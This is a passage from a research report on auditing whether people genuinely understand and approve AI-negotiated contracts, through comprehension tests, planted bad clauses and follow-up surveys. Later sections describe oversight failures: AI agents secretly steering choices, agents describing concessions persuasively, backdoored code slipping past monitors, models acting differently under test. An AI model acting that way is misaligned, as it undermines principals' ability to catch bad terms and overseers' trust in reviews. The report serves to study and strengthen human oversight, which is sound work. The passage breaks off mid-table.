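| Recall | With the contract closed, what must you do if a customer brings a claim against the mill over your bread? | Pay the mill's losses and costs, up to $40,000 per claim, if it notified you within 30 days |
| Recognition | Which of these terms is in the contract? (a) The mill covers your losses from such claims. (b) You cover the mill's losses, up to a limit. (c) Each side bears its own losses. (d) The mill's insurer pays for both. | (b) |
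| Application | A customer breaks a tooth on your bread and sues the mill. The mill learns of the claim on March 1, writes to you on April 15 and pays $25,000 to settle. What do you owe the mill? | Nothing, because the mill took 45 days to write |

An owner who guesses "nothing" would get the last question right, so the tester should also ask a version with different facts. For example, if the mill had written on March 20 and lost $60,000, the bakery would owe $40,000.

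Failing to recall a term is weak evidence that the owner approved it carelessly, because they may have weighed the $40,000 limit on Monday and forgotten it by Friday. Recognizing a term is easier, since the options remind the owner of it. Applying a term is closest to what genuine ratification requires, because an owner who can't work out what a clause would cost can't tell it from a worse one.

The legal psychology paper *Cognitive Processing Style May Represent a Threat to Making Competent Plea Decisions*, from Palo Alto University, distinguishes basic comprehension from "appreciation", the ability to apply information to one's own situation. The bakery's owner might calculate every payment correctly and still believe that no customer would ever sue over the bakery's bread.

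People do much worse when asked to apply a term than when asked to recognize it. In *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences* (2015), Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues showed 668 American adults a typical credit card contract. Its arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, was printed in bold, with parts in italics and capitals. Forty-three percent of respondents recognized that the contract contained an arbitration clause, but 61 percent of those thought they could still take a large dispute to court. Fewer than 9 percent of all respondents knew both that the clause was there and that it would stop them from suing.

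Recall can be lower still. Sovern and colleagues describe a survey by Zev Eigen of 37 employees whose company had made them sign an arbitration agreement. Two-thirds remembered signing it, but only three remembered that it required arbitration.

Letting people consult the document during a test prevents errors of memory, but other errors remain. When the Federal Trade Commission tested mortgage disclosure forms in 2007, half of the respondents could not identify the loan amount even while looking at the form, and two-thirds did not recognize that they would pay a penalty for refinancing within two years. A drawback of open-book tests is that the questions direct people to the right clause. The bakery's owner could find the renewal terms on page 27 once a tester mentioned them, even without having looked at that page before approving.

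### Luck and prior knowledge

A person who knows nothing will get one in four four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose that a share K of people know the answer and everyone else picks at random among m options. The share of correct answers, p, is then

p = K + (1 − K) / m

and solving for K gives the usual correction for guessing:

K = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing can change how well people seem to understand a text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) asked 4,563 people five-option questions about difficult texts. Those who read the original texts, and could look back at them, got 44.3 percent right. The correction lowers that score to about 30 percent.

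The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but they often don't. The credit card contract stated twice, in bold, that customers could not join class actions, in which many customers sue together. Among respondents who thought they knew whether they could join one, only 20 percent correctly said they could not. Random guessing would have split them evenly, and the formula gives a K of −60 percent. A negative share of knowers is impossible, so the result suggests that many respondents shared a false belief. Sovern and colleagues suggest that many people think they have a right to go to court that no form contract can take away. Such a belief may be more dangerous than ignorance, because an owner who knows they don't understand a clause can ask about it.

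A tendency to agree can also inflate scores. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* describes a consent questionnaire that lets people agree with a statement, disagree or say they are unsure. In this very small study, all 15 participants correctly agreed that they had joined a clinical trial. But 13 also agreed that all the treatments in the trial were standard, and nobody gave the correct answer, "disagree". A test therefore needs enough false statements to catch people who agree with everything.

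People may also know an answer before they read the contract. A baker who has signed five flour contracts might expect to cover the mill's losses because the other five required it. To measure this prior knowledge, the tester needs a baseline group of similar people who answer the same questions without seeing the agreement. If 50 percent of the baseline group and 60 percent of the readers get the indemnity question right, reading added 10 percentage points, a fifth of the possible gain. Guidroz and colleagues had no such baseline, since their control group read the original texts. They excluded people with a background in the subject, which reduces prior knowledge but doesn't measure it.

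Where an owner's knowledge came from makes no difference to ratification. An owner who learned how indemnities work from an earlier contract understands the clause as well as one who learned it from the current contract. A baseline score from people who haven't read the terms matters when a company wants to know whether its approval step improves understanding, since it might otherwise credit the step with knowledge its managers already had. The baseline also helps identify the terms people most need to read. Most bakers, for example, will guess standard terms correctly but get unusual ones wrong.

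### Patients who join clinical trials

Researchers have tested understanding most thoroughly in medicine, where patients must give informed consent before joining a trial. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 135 groups of participants. The share who understood varied a good deal from one element of informed consent to another.

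| What participants understood | Pooled share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Participation was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| Some participants would receive a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9 percent of patients could name at least one risk, compared with 67.0 percent who understood the risks in studies that tested understanding. Naming a risk requires recall, which is harder than answering some other kinds of question. That could explain the gap, but the two figures come from partly different groups of patients.

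Two rows in the table cover what people need to know to give a genuine answer, rather than the content of the deal. About a quarter of participants did not know that they could leave, and more than a third did not know that they had an alternative treatment. A patient who wrongly believes they cannot refuse will decide as if that were true. Someone testing the bakery's owner should therefore ask what would happen if the owner refused, as well as what the contract says.

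The scores did not improve over 30 years, which suggests that understanding does not improve automatically as consent procedures mature. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review, also describes patients' comprehension as limited. Neither review provides a standard for contracts. The studies that Tam and colleagues combined used different questions, and their results varied widely. Some tested patients right after they consented, and others tested them years later, when they had had time to forget. Patients can also correct a mistake by leaving the trial, while a bakery that misunderstands a three-year contract remains bound.

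### Defendants who tell the judge that they understand

A plea bargain is closer to an AI-negotiated agreement, because a lawyer often negotiates it and the defendant then approves it. It differs in that a defendant who refuses may face a much longer prison sentence. In 2018, 97.4 percent of US federal criminal cases ended in a plea bargain (Reed, Franz and colleagues, 2022, *Reported Experiences with Plea Bargaining*). Before accepting a plea, the judge questions the defendant to check that they understand the charges and the rights they are giving up.

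In *Voluntary, Knowing, and Intelligent Pleas* (2012), Allison Redlich and Alicia Summers tested whether defendants who say they understand their guilty pleas actually do. They interviewed people who had just pleaded guilty and asked them questions like the ones judges ask. Of these people, 89 percent said they understood the plea process, 96 percent the possible penalties, and 87 percent the legal proceedings. When the same people then took a comprehension test, two-thirds got at least 60 percent of the questions wrong.

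Newer data show a similar gap. Redlich, Quas and Bettens, in *The Ultimate Legal Fiction*, report that most defendants who had just pleaded guilty could not fully define words such as "plea", "right" and "appeal". They conclude that yes-or-no questions are a poor way to check whether a plea is valid. Defining words is a severe test, since a defendant who cannot define "plea" may still know exactly how long the sentence is. But plea forms are also hard to read. According to a project record on Grantome, a database of research grants, defendants read at about a sixth-grade level on average, and only 4.3 percent of the forms in one sample were understandable at that level.

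Some defendants say yes because the setting makes it hard to refuse. *Rushed Justice and Linguistic Marginalization* (Smith, Stice and Izes, 2025) describes hurried hearings and a heavy police presence in two courts for minor offenses, which pushed people into "tick-box consent", agreeing because they assumed they had to in order to proceed. A manager with 40 contracts waiting may tick "I have read and understood the terms" for much the same reason.

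People also overrate their understanding when nobody is pressing them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, and when they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was greater for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

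An indemnity clause has a mechanism, as a zipper does, though people may not think about the two in exactly the same way. A claim starts a 30-day clock, a letter stops it, and a limit caps the payment. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing what something is for with knowing how it works. An owner who knows that the clause is "about who pays if someone sues" may feel that they understand it without knowing that a late letter cancels the debt. A tester could ask the owner to explain the clause step by step before rating their own understanding. That should make the rating more realistic, and it gives the tester an explanation to score.

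In the credit card study, Sovern later wrote, people who thought they had read and understood more of the contract answered more questions correctly. But even those who claimed to have read and understood all of it averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight.

### Whether AI summaries raise understanding or only confidence

An AI summary might help an owner understand a contract, or only make it feel easier to understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a reason to expect the second effect. People may believe they know something because they could easily look it up with a search engine or an AI system, and they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

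In the largest experiment, Guidroz and colleagues, all at Google, used the company's Gemini models to rewrite short texts in simpler language while keeping as much of the content as possible. Across all six subjects, the simplified texts raised scores from 44.3 to 48.2 percent, or from about 30 to 35 percent after correction for guessing. The gain was 3.5 percentage points for law, which covered excerpts from documents such as contracts and housing agreements, and 14.6 points for biomedical articles.

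Confidence also rose, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. This does not by itself show overconfidence, because people who understand more should feel more confident. But confidence also rose significantly in biology and literature, two subjects for which Guidroz and colleagues do not report gains in accuracy. They conclude that greater confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension and that researchers need to measure both.

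This experiment overstates the benefit of AI summaries in one respect, because the models' output was meant to keep everything in the text, while the bakery's half-page summary left out the clauses on pages 22 and 27. It may understate the benefit in other respects, because it used Gemini 1.5 models, which are far behind those of late 2026, and its participants had no stake in the contracts they read. Someone about to sign a lease might gain more from a clear explanation.

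Guidroz and colleagues wrote their questions before seeing the simplified versions, and anyone who tests an AI summary should do the same. If a tester drew the questions from the bakery's summary, the owner could score 100 percent without knowing anything about automatic renewal.

Newer experiments let readers ask an AI system questions. *ReLay* (2026) tested 50 people on health texts, comparing interactive AI summaries with fixed summaries written by people. Neither the number nor the length of the messages readers sent predicted how much their scores improved. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat many or long messages as evidence of understanding. *JudgmentLens* (2026) compared an AI reading tool with ordinary PDFs of court judgments, and scored its 16 lay readers' comprehension separately from how well they felt they had understood.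 A company testing contract summaries should also measure the two separately, with more people and its own contracts.

### Relying on someone who understands

A perfect score on a comprehension test does not make an approval genuine if the owner has no acceptable alternative to agreeing. Tam and colleagues likewise list understanding and voluntariness as separate parts of informed consent.

An approval can be genuine even if the owner scores zero, since the owner may rely on a lawyer who understands the contract. American courts accept some such reliance. Reed and colleagues describe *Bradshaw v. Stumpf*, in which the Supreme Court treated a guilty plea to aggravated murder as "knowing" because the record showed that the defendant's lawyer had explained the charge. The defendant said he had not understood that the charge required a specific intent. Reed and colleagues object that this standard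 measures whether, in the judge's view, someone explained the choice sufficiently, rather than whether the defendant understood it.

For ratification, an adviser's explanation of the terms matters less than what the adviser would have done if the terms had been worse. In *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas*, Kelsey Henderson and Lora Levett (2018) show how much an adviser can change a decision. They adapted an experiment in which researchers accuse students of cheating and offer a lighter punishment to those who confess. Without an adviser, 35 percent of the innocent participants confessed. That share fell to 4 percent when an adviser recommended fighting the accusation and rose to 58 percent when an adviser recommended the deal. When an adviser only explained the options, 47 percent confessed, so information without a recommendation gave no visible protection.

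People may therefore follow bad advice as readily as good advice, so an auditor should test the adviser as well as the owner. If the bakery's lawyer would warn about 80 percent of bad terms and the owner would act on 90 percent of the warnings, the bakery would catch 72 percent of bad terms, even if the owner couldn't answer any questions about the contract. But the owner would need to know whom the lawyer works for, whether the lawyer read the whole agreement, and what the lawyer warned about, so questions about these would test this owner better than the ones about page 19.

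The negotiating agent is a poor choice for this role, even though it could probably answer every question about the contract. It has already accepted the terms on the owner's behalf, and whatever led it to accept a bad clause may also lead it to recommend that clause. A second AI system from another developer would be more independent, though it might miss some of the same problems. As with the lawyer, the auditor would have to find out how often the second system notices bad terms.

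Comprehension scores are therefore most useful for ruling out genuine approval. If the owner misunderstands the renewal clause, and nobody who understands it advised them, their approval could hardly have depended on what the clause meant. So the auditor also needs to know who else reviewed the contract.

### Which terms to test

A 30-page contract may contain a hundred separate terms, and no owner will take a test on all of them before every approval. An average over many terms would also be misleading. Suppose the owner understands nine out of ten terms but not the renewal clause, which accounts for 60 percent of the money at stake. The plain score is 90 percent, but a score that weights each term by the money at stake is only 40 percent. This is a strong reason to ask a few applied questions about the terms that could do the most harm. Such a test might take five minutes, so the owner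 could take it before signing, when a wrong answer can still lead them to review the terms.

But the result can depend on who chooses those terms. A negotiating agent might ask about the 4 percent discount and the three-year term. A lawyer might concentrate on liability and overlook a delivery time that would ruin the morning's baking. The owner knows what matters to the bakery but can't request a question about a clause they have never heard of.

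The credit card study provoked an argument of this kind. Part of its funding came from an endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members have an interest in keeping disputes in court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Some thoughts on the St. John's School of Law's analysis* (2014), a commentary by industry-side lawyers, called the survey deeply flawed because it did not examine how consumers actually fare in arbitration. The respondents still misunderstood the clause. But if arbitration served consumers just as well as court, their misunderstanding would do them little harm, and the clause would not be among the few terms worth testing.

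Setting a pass mark involves a similar judgment. Sovern calculated that 96 percent of respondents would have failed if the passing grade had been 65 percent. That grade requires at least six correct answers out of eight, but nothing in the contract justifies that threshold. For a particular decision, correctly answering one question about a crucial clause may matter more than correctly answering the other seven.

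A company can limit the problem by dividing up the choice of which terms to test. The owner could state before the negotiation which outcomes would hurt most, and a lawyer with no stake in the deal could add to the test any terms that are unusual or could cause large losses. The tester could then pick a few more terms at random, which also makes it harder to coach the owner. The owner and the lawyer might still overlook something important, but the agent would not influence which of its concessions the owner must understand.

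## Planted terms: experiments that check whether reviewers notice a bad clause

An auditor can directly measure how often reviewers catch bad terms by planting some. Before an agreement reaches the reviewer, the auditor inserts a term that the principal would refuse, then records whether the reviewer objects. The auditor removes the planted term before it can bind anyone, whether or not the reviewer objects.

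At the bakery, a tester could change page 27 so that the flour contract renews for ten years instead of three. The change would appear only on the owner's screen, so the mill would never see it. If the owner clicked "approve", the software would hold back the signature, point out the clause and restore the real text.

A planted clause tests whether the owner finds a bad term without the hint that a comprehension question gives about where to look. The test also covers everyone who helps with the review. If the owner passes the contract to a lawyer who spots the ten years, the bakery has caught the clause.

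### Agreeing to give up a child or a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. One clause, which Sovern quotes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Another let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. The terms of service would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the planted clauses.

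If 7 percent declined but only 2 percent noticed the clauses, most of those who declined had some other reason. The gap was wider when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated their experiment with Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*. Instead of their first-born child, users had to hand over a kidney within six months and at their own expense. Of the 500 participants, 83 refused the terms, but only four mentioned the kidney when asked about their concerns.

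The catch rate in this second study is 16.6 percent if every refusal counts as a catch, and 0.8 percent if only participants who mentioned the clause count. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. People who refused had spent no longer on the terms, on average, than people who accepted, which suggests they were generally wary rather than reading more closely. Refusing also had no consequences, because the survey continued either way. But the lower figure may be slightly too low, since the question about concerns was open-ended and someone who took the clause for a joke might not have listed it.

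Neither figure predicts how a manager would treat an AI-negotiated contract. The participants paid nothing, nobody had negotiated on their behalf, and the older group had been told that they were evaluating the site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. The experiments do show that a person can accept an outrageous term without noticing it, and that a tester has to find out why a reviewer refused before concluding that the reviewer noticed the planted term.

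### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic ran a much larger test in 2026 on the permission prompts in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

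The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment compares different people and does not track anyone's decline. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in each group. If 100 people had seen the command late and five had caught it, the true catch rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

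The setting could have biased the overall result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it wanted to replace manual approval with its automated checker.

The company ran the checker on the same commands, and the checker blocked 937 (89 percent). Readers can calculate the overlap between the two kinds of review from the published figures.

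| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the checker would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Hurried human approval might add just as little at a company that already screens its contracts with a second AI system, though more in a contract than in a command depends on what the principal wants.

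Anthropic's account of this experiment leaves out how often the testers and the checker stopped safe commands. The testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If they refused safe commands just as often, they had no ability to recognize danger. They had some if they refused only 3 percent of safe commands, which is the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts.

### A display that made people more confident

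Poor displays may explain some missed errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The researchers used the agent's own mistakes instead of planted ones, which are less realistic, and checked the correct answers separately.

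In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Those three still did not get the right answer.

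The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A bakery owner could make the same mistake after reading an agent's account of how it compared three mills and bargained hard with the cheapest.

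For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to its supporting evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
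| Confidence after identifying an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 48 judgments per interface, the difference in accuracy comes to two answers. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of answer imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with either interface. With the new interface, they rejected two fewer correct answers, which accounts for the difference in accuracy. Participants who missed an error were also more certain with the new interface that there was none.

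Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The new interface put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent's own record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect these marks contributed to the false confidence. A contract summary with a green check mark next to "renewal terms" could give the bakery's owner the same false confidence.

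### Why rare bad terms are easy to miss

Half of the answers in that last study were wrong, but a good negotiating agent might bring back one bad contract in 100. Reviewers' performance when errors are common is a poor guide to their performance when errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

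Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 contracts, ten of which are bad, and the effect is as large for contracts as it was for Wolfe's images. In a test where half of the contracts contain a planted term, the manager would miss 7 percent of the planted terms. At that rate, the manager would approve about one of the ten bad contracts, but the actual number would be three.

The effect also occurs among professionals, including radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. But nobody in these studies was reading contracts. A weapon in an X-ray image has a recognizable shape, while a renewal clause may be bad only in combination with a price clause five pages earlier.

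Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people produce fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which fits a shift in their threshold for reporting a target. It also reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find. These explanations suggest different remedies. A manager whose threshold is too high might respond to a reward for objecting, while one whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions.

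Most remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms.

### False weapons in the X-ray stream

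Many countries already test airport screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The fake weapon exists only on the screener's display, just as the ten-year renewal clause would exist only on the bakery owner's screen.

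Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such false targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes like an L. Ten percent of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra images through the session, each containing a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the T's in the ordinary images. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, unlike in the earlier research with bursts of targets.

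In a further experiment, people searched for both T's and O's, and the share of additional images containing each letter varied. The more often a letter appeared in those images, the more people improved at finding it. Eye tracking indicated that they had learned where to look, not that they were searching more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues conclude that false targets help by making a particular kind of target seem more common, and that they need to closely resemble the real ones.

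A company that plants only bad prices may train its managers to check prices but do little to improve how they read renewal clauses. The catch rate in its tests would rise while its contracts still contained bad renewal terms.

Planting terms changes the behavior it measures, so a company also has to decide whether it wants to measure how well managers review contracts or improve it. A manager who expects a planted term every week will probably read more carefully than one who doesn't, so the catch rate applies only while the tests continue. That is not a problem if the company makes the tests permanent, as airports have done. To estimate how well managers review without the tests, it should plant terms so rarely that they barely change how common bad contracts are, but then collecting enough results takes a long time.

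Planting terms to improve review may also work no better than other uses of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (test cases known to contain a target) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A company might catch as many bad clauses by giving important contracts to a second reader, though it would not learn its catch rate that way.

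### How many terms to plant

A catch rate from a sample needs a margin of error. If reviewers catch a share p of n planted terms, an approximate 95 percent interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Anthropic's 143 catches out of 1,053, this gives 13.6 percent plus or minus 2.1 points. The interval covers only random variation in which testers and commands were chosen, not the difference between paid testers and developers working on their own code, which could be much larger than two points.

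The formula fails when a reviewer catches every planted term, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m and each catch is independent, the chance of catching all n terms is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

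| Planted terms, all caught | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a manager who misses a quarter of bad terms would catch ten planted terms out of ten about one time in 18. To show that a manager misses fewer than 1 percent, an auditor would need the manager to catch about 300 planted terms in a row. Few managers could review that many test contracts in addition to their real ones. The company could pool the results of 30 managers with ten terms each, but it would learn the average miss rate and little about any one manager.

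Anthropic's study gave each tester only one trial, so it can't show whether all testers had the same 13.6 percent chance of catching the command, or whether about one in seven were alert throughout and the rest not at all. If a company's managers all had the same small chance of catching a bad clause, the company would have to change its review process. If a few managers were consistently alert, it could send them the important contracts. To find out which was true, it would have to test each manager several times.

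The tester also needs untouched controls, which are similar contracts without a planted term. Suppose managers refuse 60 of 200 contracts with a planted term and 40 of 200 controls. The apparent catch rate is 30 percent, but managers refuse 20 percent of contracts anyway. The correction for guessing on comprehension tests works here too. If a share K of managers catch the planted term and the others refuse at the usual rate, then

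0.30 = K + (1 − K) × 0.20

and K is 12.5 percent. The NameDrop experiments had no version without the planted clauses, so nobody knows how many of the 83 older adults would have refused ordinary terms.

Control contracts can mislead if they contain bad terms that the tester overlooked. If a manager refuses one because of such a term, the tester would wrongly record a false alarm. Asking managers to explain each refusal would reveal some of these cases. It would also show whether they refused a test contract because of the planted term or for another reason.

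### How bad the planted term should be

Testers can get almost any result by choosing the right planted term. A clause on page one of a flour contract that gives the supplier ownership of the buyer's business would be hard to miss, while every reviewer might overlook a delivery window that is 20 minutes too long. Testers therefore have to decide how harmful the term should be and, separately, how easy it should be to find.

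Extreme terms give a result that nobody can dispute. If participants approve a clause that takes one of their kidneys, they cannot say that they weighed it and found it acceptable. But extreme terms mainly test whether a person has read the text, because anyone who reads one will recognize it as bad. They are also unrealistic, since an AI agent that negotiates badly is more likely to accept a slightly one-sided price formula than a term this extreme.

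Milder terms are more realistic and test judgment as well as reading, but they are harder to score. The bakery's owner might see a six-month notice period, decide the discount is worth it, and approve. The tester would count this as a miss, although the approval was genuine. To avoid this, the tester can ask the owner before the negotiation which terms would be unacceptable, and plant only those.

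A better design varies how bad the same clause is. In a hypothetical example, two managers review many three-year contracts that differ only in how much notice the company must give to prevent renewal.

| Notice required | Approved by manager A | Approved by manager B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 97% |
| 6 months | 70% | 96% |
| 12 months | 25% | 97% |
| 24 months | 5% | 97% |

Manager A approves less often as the clause gets worse, which the definition of genuine ratification requires, while Manager B's approval does not depend on the clause. A test that used only one-month notice periods could not have told the two apart. This design needs more contracts than a simple test, but it also shows how bad a term must be before a manager acts.

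What the test measures also depends on when the tester inserts the term. If the term goes into the contract before an AI system writes the summary, the test covers both the summary and the person who relies on it. If it goes in afterwards, the summary cannot mention it, so the test covers only whether the person checks the contract itself. A company that wants to know what gets through its whole process should insert the term before the summary is written, but it needs to run both versions to find out where the process fails.

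### Testing people on a live agreement

Tests on real agreements are more realistic than tests on invented ones, but they raise ethical and legal problems. The most serious is that the planted term might take effect. If the software failed to restore the real text, the bakery would be left with a ten-year renewal. Keeping the planted term out of the copy sent to the mill makes this much less likely. Anthropic's test was safer still, because the dangerous command was only ever text on a screen.

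If the tester removes the planted term after the owner approves the contract, the owner has not approved the agreement that binds the bakery. For example, the owner might approve a contract that renews for ten years, and the software might then sign one that renews for three. The argument that anyone who accepts ten years would surely accept three is weaker if the owner has to rely on the approval in a dispute. The tester should therefore reveal the planted term, show the real text and ask for a new decision. The tester must also intercept refusals before they reach the mill, which might otherwise withdraw its offer over a clause it never proposed.

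Planted terms deceive the reviewer. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch got approval from a university ethics board before telling participants that they were evaluating a real site. A company can avoid much of the deception by telling its managers that it sometimes plants terms, without saying when. Airport screeners work under this arrangement. Managers who know about the tests may review more carefully, but a company that tests permanently has no reason to object to that.

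Testing is harder to defend when a developer does it to its own customers without asking them. The bakery's owner is the principal, not an employee, and has paid for an agent that is supposed to report what the mill offered. If the developer can show false terms for a good purpose, the owner has to trust that it will never do so for a bad one. The owner could agree to the tests in advance, and an outside auditor could keep a record of every planted term. Even then, a system that can display a text different from the real contract is a security risk, because an intruder could use it to hide a real bad clause.

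Tests also take reviewers' time and may damage their trust in each other or in the other side. An owner who finds the ten-year clause might call the mill and accuse it of cheating before learning that the clause was a test. Immediate feedback limits this harm. If managers believe the company will punish them for every miss, they can protect themselves by refusing more contracts, good and bad alike. Using the results for training, at least at first, gives them less reason to do so.

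Where these problems are too serious, a company can use old contracts or simulated negotiations, so that a mistake cannot bind anyone. The results are less realistic because reviewers may recognize that nothing is at stake.

### Proposals to test the people who oversee AI

Two papers from 2026 propose planted errors as a regular check on human oversight of AI. One is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. It recommends that companies that let AI agents do more and more of their AI research report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It notes that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose contents the regulator knows and the laboratory does not.

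Pistillo and colleagues' other proposal is closer to ratification. People would still make some decisions, such as whether to start a very large training run or release a model, even if an AI agent prepared the recommendation. Companies would plant flawed recommendations among the real ones and report how many their staff overrode. To show why this is needed, Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. That figure should be compared with how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent's influence.

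The rule of three limits what this second measure could show. A company might make only ten such decisions a year. Even if it planted ten more recommendations, all flawed, and its staff overrode every one, they might still miss a quarter of flawed recommendations in the long run. Half of the recommendations would also be planted, which would make the staff unusually suspicious. The same difficulty applies to a company's largest contracts, where good review matters most and there are the fewest chances to test it. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that such tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

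Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes tracking how often software security reviewers catch planted faults over time, with matched controls and separate results for each type of fault. Ghanem recommends that testers keep these faults secret and replace them regularly. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override an AI system with how often it is known to be wrong, since someone who never overrides a system that makes mistakes is not reviewing its work. The paper contains no new experiment.

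Its most useful idea for contracts is a ratio for checking whether planted faults resemble real ones. The tester divides the reviewer's miss rate for the AI system's own faults by their miss rate for faults from an independent source. If a manager misses 30 percent of planted terms but 60 percent of the bad terms that the negotiating agent accepted, the ratio is 2, and the planted test shows only half the manager's miss rate for the agent's own bad terms. This could happen if the agent describes its concessions persuasively, or if the manager has read so many of its contracts that its habits seem normal. To calculate the ratio, someone has to identify the agent's bad terms independently of the manager, and some of those will come to light only after the agreement takes effect.

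## Follow-up studies: how often approved terms later surprise the people bound by them

Some bad terms get past every reviewer and are noticed only once the agreement is in force. To find them, an auditor can later ask the people bound by the agreement which terms were unexpected and unwelcome. The resulting surprise rate covers the terms the agent actually negotiated, including ones that no tester would have thought to plant. But it relies on what people say they expected, and they may not notice a surprising term for years.

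### Which surprises count

For each term, the auditor needs to know whether the principal expected it when they approved the agreement, and whether they would have accepted it if they had known about it and been free to refuse. Suppose an auditor asks the bakery's owner both questions about all 100 terms of the flour contract.

| | Acceptable to the owner | Not acceptable to the owner |
|---|---|---|
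| Expected | 70 terms, such as delivery on Mondays | 6 terms, such as payment in advance |
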